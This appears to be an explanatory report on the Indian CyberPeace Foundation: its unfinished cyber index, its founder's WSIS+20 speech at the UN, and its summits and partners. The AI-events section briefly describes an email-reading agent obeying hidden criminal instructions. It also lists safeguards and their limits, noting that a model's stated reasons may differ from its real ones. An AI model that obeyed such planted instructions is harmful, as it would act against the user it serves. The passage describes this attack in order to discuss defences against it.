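At the launch, Kumar said the foundation would put its comparison of the index with other indices on its website, and he invited anyone interested to join a Global Advisory Council through a Google form. There is no sign of a published comparison or list of council members. The foundation also said in the announcement that it expected a pilot version of the index "later this year", meaning 2025.

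On 26 October 2025 the foundation held an hour-long expert roundtable in Hanoi, alongside an event of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. CyberPeace (2025) called the index "forthcoming" and scheduled its launch for February, eight months after the launch in Norway. Participants were to discuss which indicators to prioritise and whether an index was a useful approach at all. The foundation had therefore not settled the basic design four months after presenting the dashboard, though it makes sense to ask experts such questions before collecting data. In its notice, the foundation promised feedback from several sectors and regions but did not report what anyone recommended.

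The obvious occasion for the second launch would have been the foundation's Global CyberPeace Summit, held in New Delhi from 8 to 10 February 2026. Digital Terminal's *Global CyberPeace Summit 2026 Concludes with Focus on Trust and Safety* (2026) lists the announcements from the first two days, including an alliance on quantum threats and a centre for car cybersecurity. SME Channels' *Global CyberPeace Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam with Landmark Announcements* (2026) adds a book launch on the last day. Neither article mentions the index, and neither do the foundation's own accounts of the first day (CyberPeace's *Inaugural Session*, 2026), the second day (CyberPeace, 2026) and the summit as a whole (CyberPeace, 2026). The foundation is unlikely to have left the launch of its own index out of all three.

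Work on the index continued. Jindal Global University, a private university near Delhi, later announced that its Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation was collaborating with the foundation on the index's "development", which suggests that the index was still unfinished. Nikhil Naren, an assistant director of the centre, leads the work with Kumar and Neeraj Soni, a research analyst at the foundation. Naren had moderated a roundtable at the CyberPeace Summit 2026. This was probably the February event, because the centre's *Newsletter on AI, Law & Regulation* (April 2026) lists "measuring trust in cyberspace" among the topics its members discussed before India's AI summit later in February.

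The centre belongs to the university's law school, so it could help most with the pillars on AI governance and cybercrime. The university's announcement does not mention a statistician or a survey organisation, the kind of partner Stynik had recommended. It describes the framework in almost the same words the foundation used in June 2025, with the same eight pillars in the same order.

By early December 2026 there was still no public pilot, method or country score. The foundation had missed its 2025 date for the pilot, and there is no evidence that the February launch took place.

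## Statements to the UN and consultations on digital and AI governance

On 16 December 2025, while the index was unfinished, Kumar addressed the General Assembly in New York at the high-level meeting that concluded WSIS+20. It was the foundation's most prominent UN appearance so far. Kumar, who spoke last that day, listed online harms and proposed a worldwide network of cyber first responders.

### Who gave the speech

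Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) wrongly credits the speech to the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva. In the transcript, the chair gives the floor to "CyberPeace", and only Digital Watch's speaker label and summary add "Institute". The same transcript also labels Iran's speech as Iraq's, although the speaker ends by pledging Iran's cooperation.

The UN's page for the meeting, United Nations' *Assemblée générale, 66e séance plénière, 80e session* (2025), has a video but no transcript, so the best evidence is UN DESA's *Stakeholders List of Speakers* (2025). It lists Vineet Kumar, "Founder and Global President" of CyberPeace, as entry 11 of 25. The Geneva institute is not on the list.

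New Kerala's *CyberPeace Founder Addresses UN WSIS+20, Calls for Strengthened Multistakeholder Cyber Governance* (2025), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, attributes nearly the same text to Kumar. The institute took part in the review separately, and Global Partners Digital (2025) lists it among the groups that endorsed a joint civil society statement on human rights.

The invitation to speak was a distinction. Baerbock (2025), the president of the General Assembly, told member states a week earlier that she intended to invite the 25 listed speakers. Six came from UN agencies, and the others included Microsoft, Meta, ICANN and the Internet Society. By comparison, UN DESA's *Eligible Stakeholders Encouraged to Participate in the High-level meeting* (2025) has 136 entries. The ANI report calls the occasion a recognition of the foundation's "pioneering leadership", but neither UN list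 contains that assessment.

### The harms, the priorities and the first responders

Kumar said that AI was intensifying cyber threats, which hit hardest the communities least able to respond. He listed:

- attacks on hospitals, critical infrastructure, schools and small businesses, including ransomware
- online exploitation of children and child sexual abuse material
- abuse of the domain name system, for instance to run phishing sites
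- deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation
- organised scam operations and human trafficking

He emphasized "organized crime centers" and trafficking. He presumably meant scam compounds like those in Cambodia, which he had described in Riyadh a year earlier.

He then asked governments and others to focus on four priorities. The first two were to build cyber resilience through training and exercises, and to better protect children, older people, humanitarian workers and frontline public services. The others were to put trust and human rights at the core of internet governance, and to involve individuals and communities in cybersecurity.

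These priorities only loosely match the harms. None deals directly with scam compounds, which require police cooperation across borders. Kumar did not mention the UN cybercrime convention, which Uruguay told the same session it had signed in Hanoi that October, along with 63 other states. He also did not say how governments should regulate AI, although he had blamed it for making the threats worse.

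His most specific proposal was the network of "cyber ambassadors" and first responders. They would work in communities, schools, civil society groups and local institutions, giving early warning of threats, teaching online safety, supporting survivors and connecting people to national and international help.

The idea has some appeal because a person who has just lost money to a scam may find it easier to ask a neighbour for help than to go to the police. But supporting a survivor of child sexual abuse takes very different skills from teaching a class about passwords, and a badly trained volunteer could destroy evidence or reveal a survivor's identity. Kumar did not say who would vet and supervise the responders, who would pay for them, or whether a UN body would have any role.

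CyberPeace's *Latest Happenings*, the foundation's events page, lists some of its training in India. In January 2026 the foundation held a workshop for operators of 1930, the national cybercrime helpline, who already take calls from victims. Other workshops covered misinformation, family safety and general security awareness, and Google or its charitable arm supported several of them. The entries do not give the number of people trained or describe a case in which a responder helped someone, so they neither confirm nor refute Kumar's total of 230,000.

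### The speech and the outcome document

The speech almost certainly came too late to affect the outcome document. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision is dated 13 December, three days before Kumar spoke, and states adopted the final version the day after his speech. The autumn consultations offered better opportunities to change the wording. UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Virtual Stakeholder Consultations* (2025) lists speakers for two days of online discussion in October on the first draft, and UN DESA scheduled another consultation for 14 November. Any evidence of the foundation's influence would have to come from these consultations or earlier.

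The two texts do overlap:

| Kumar's priority | Closest passages in the outcome document | Missing from those passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training and cyber exercises | Renewed focus on capacity building, education and sharing knowledge | Cyber exercises |
| Protecting the most vulnerable | Commitments to children, older people, refugees and others; action against child sexual exploitation | Humanitarian workers and frontline public services |
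| Trust and human rights | The same rights online as offline; safeguards and remedies for abuses | Nothing that Kumar specified |
| Involving communities | Digital skills for protecting one's own security and privacy; support for local experts | First responders or a similar volunteer network |

Much of this is standard UN language. The UN General Assembly's passage on capacity building, for example, explicitly repeats a call from its 2015 review. The document is more specific than the speech on human rights, asking states to refrain from internet shutdowns and to use surveillance technology only where lawful, necessary and proportionate.

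The document's sections on security, human rights and AI include a promise to cooperate against misinformation and the manipulation of information, but do not mention deepfakes, ransomware, scams or human trafficking. The AI section is mainly about giving developing countries access to training, models, data and computing power, whereas Kumar was concerned with the criminal use of AI.

Press coverage overstated how close the document was to the foundation's agenda. Deccan Herald's *UN General Assembly WSIS+20 meet* (2025), another version of the ANI report, reported that the Assembly had adopted the document to counter growing cyber threats. Only five of the document's more than 120 paragraphs are in its security section, and states described closing digital divides as "a core priority".

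Kumar's position also differed from the Indian government's. He wanted a stronger multistakeholder approach, particularly to complex cyber threats. The United Nations press summary *General Assembly Speakers Push to Close Digital Divides* (2025), which does not mention Kumar's speech, reports that India's delegate supported the multistakeholder model "except on matters of national security". Governments often treat attacks on hospitals and critical infrastructure as national security matters, so India's exception could exclude groups like the foundation from some of the discussions they most want to join, a possibility Kumar did not address.

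### The WSIS session in New Delhi

On 10 February 2026, a WSIS session took place at the foundation's summit in New Delhi. ITU listed the 45-minute session under the names of both WSIS and the foundation, with Gitanjali Sah, who coordinates the WSIS process at ITU, as moderator.

Several of the panellists had a direct role in WSIS. Cynthia Lesufi of South Africa chaired the ITU working group on WSIS. Isabelle Lois, a Swiss official, was a vice-chair of the UN commission that reviews progress on the summit's goals. Jennifer Chung of DotAsia co-convened a group that advised the WSIS+20 negotiators on how to involve stakeholders. The other panellists were Kumar, Samiran Gupta of ICANN and Rajesh Pant, a retired general who used to coordinate India's national cybersecurity policy.

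This was a more relevant audience for a proposal on WSIS than the foundation's IGF panels had been. But the ITU's page is a programme and has no record of what anyone said. Participants were to develop recommendations for carrying out the WSIS goals up to 2035, but the page includes none. It links the session to all 11 WSIS "action lines", the areas of work that governments agreed in 2003, which range from farming to the media. Kumar's biography on the page more realistically links the foundation's work to two of them, capacity building and security.

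The session was also to feature the iSAFE Hackathon 2026, in which participants would use technology, including generative AI, to address online threats. The foundation had earlier called it "Secure AI for Everyone", but the ITU's description mostly fits using AI to improve safety, such as by detecting abusive images, rather than making AI itself secure, such as by stopping attackers from manipulating a chatbot. The description includes no winning projects, so it gives no evidence of what the contest achieved.

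### AI events before India's summit

The foundation held a series of events ahead of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. On its website, it labels at least five of them official pre-summit events, including an Indian Army cyber competition and an online session for Children's Day. The label doesn't show that the government adopted any of the ideas discussed at these events.

The most technical discussion was scheduled for 19 November 2025 at a Delhi hotel. CyberPeace's *Mitigating AI Risks & AI Safety Roundtable* (2025) put the security of AI agents at the top of the agenda. These systems carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email or making purchases, which creates new ways to attack them. For instance, an agent that reads email might obey instructions a criminal has hidden in a message.

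The agenda included several possible safeguards:

| Measure | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Adds a hidden signal to AI-generated content so that software can recognise it | Criminals can use tools that add no watermark, or try to remove it |
| Provenance systems | Attach a record of where a file came from and how it changed | A missing record does not prove that a file is fake |
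| Red-teaming | Testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Testers can find flaws but cannot show that none remain |
| Sandboxing | Confines an agent to a restricted environment | An agent needs some outside access to be useful |
| Explainability logs | Record what an agent did and why | A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones |

Watermarking and provenance apply mainly to the deepfakes that Kumar raised at the UN, while sandboxing and logs are more useful for agents. Participants were also to discuss how consent works when an agent acts for someone. A person may agree to let an agent book a trip without realising that it will pass their data to several companies.

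These were topics for discussion, and the foundation has not presented them as agreed proposals. On its page, the foundation does not recommend a particular watermarking standard or minimum level of red-teaming, or say who should be responsible when an agent causes harm. The agenda allowed five minutes for "Summary & Commitments", but the page lists none.

A workshop with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare followed on 1 December at a women's technical university in Delhi. CyberPeace's *Securing the Future of AI-Powered Internet* (2025) describes practical training in protecting agents and in "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. Participants were also to practise attack and defence in opposing teams. Another workshop taught AI security to about 40 students from universities such as MIT and Harvard, according to an organisers'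 statement in The Tribune's *Global momentum builds for CyberPeace Summit 2.0 and AI safety*.

The event closest to a policy consultation was a closed roundtable on 30 January 2026, where officials, lawyers, technologists and academics discussed gaps in India's AI governance. National Law University Delhi's *Official Pre-Summit Round Table under the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) confirms that the university organised it jointly with the foundation.

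CyberPeace's *Towards Safe, Trusted, & Responsible AI in India* (2026) lists 13 themes, including deepfakes, data protection and the liability of online platforms. One question is whether India should have a dedicated ministry for AI and emerging technologies. A single ministry could coordinate policy and give the public one body to hold accountable. But health and financial regulators know their own sectors better, and a new ministry might duplicate their work. Sector-specific regulation is also a theme, so the agenda leaves both options open.

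The two hosts planned a white paper with recommendations for the government. That paper would be much better evidence of the foundation's position than the list of themes, because the hosts would have to choose between these options. CyberPeace says that its February summit also "helped shape policy conversations" before the government's event, but does not identify any decision or passage that changed as a result.

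### Submissions and the India Internet Governance Forum

It is not known whether the foundation made a submission on the Global Digital Compact. The recommendations published under a similar name came from the Geneva institute. The foundation's events page has no entry for the Compact, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance or the India Internet Governance Forum between February 2024 and December 2026.

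This is weak evidence that the foundation stayed away. The UN collected written contributions to the Compact in early 2023, before that period, and an events page might not list a written submission. The page also omits the Riyadh workshop and Kumar's speech to the General Assembly, both of which took place. A staff member could also have spoken on another organisation's IIGF panel. The foundation's role at the Indian forum remains unconfirmed without a programme or report naming its session or speaker.

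The page lists a 25 January 2025 roundtable on India's draft data protection rules, held while the government was collecting public comments. It does not show whether the foundation submitted any.

### Partners and fellow panellists

The same organisations repeatedly appear alongside the foundation, but their links with it vary widely in strength. A joint programme or event involves some shared work, but people can speak on the same panel without working together or committing their employers to anything.

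| Organisation | Strongest link on record | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | The WSIS session in New Delhi | Joint event, on the ITU's own website |
| ICANN | Certification as an At-Large Structure in 2018 | Formal affiliation |
| DotAsia | Speakers at the 2025 index launch and in New Delhi | Shared panels |
| Commonwealth Secretariat | Suresh Yadav's appearances; a plan to extend the first responder network | Shared panels; only Kumar has described the plan |
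| InMobi | Digital Jan Shakti, a digital skills initiative launched in 2025 | Joint programme, according to the foundation |
| Kaspersky | A cyber exercise in August 2024 | Joint event, according to the foundation |
| Cloudflare | The workshop on AI agents | Joint event, according to the foundation |

The foundation says it and Cloudflare "have partnered", but the only activity it describes is one afternoon of training. ICANN's certification is formal but covers only ICANN's own policy work, so it does not make ICANN a partner in the foundation's other activities.

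The foundation's corporate links matter when it gives policy advice. Google supports some of the foundation's first responder workshops, and the January roundtable covered platform liability, which directly affects Google. There is no sign that this support influenced the discussion, but readers could judge the planned white paper more easily if it disclosed the foundation's corporate funding.

Retired officials such as Pant and Rakesh Maheshwari, who was formerly at the IT ministry, give the foundation experience and contacts in government, but neither can speak for the government now. Maheshwari spoke at the February summit, whose speaker list also includes Sanjay Seth, a serving junior defence minister who represents Ranchi in parliament. Seth's presence shows that the foundation can attract senior politicians but is not evidence of a government partnership.
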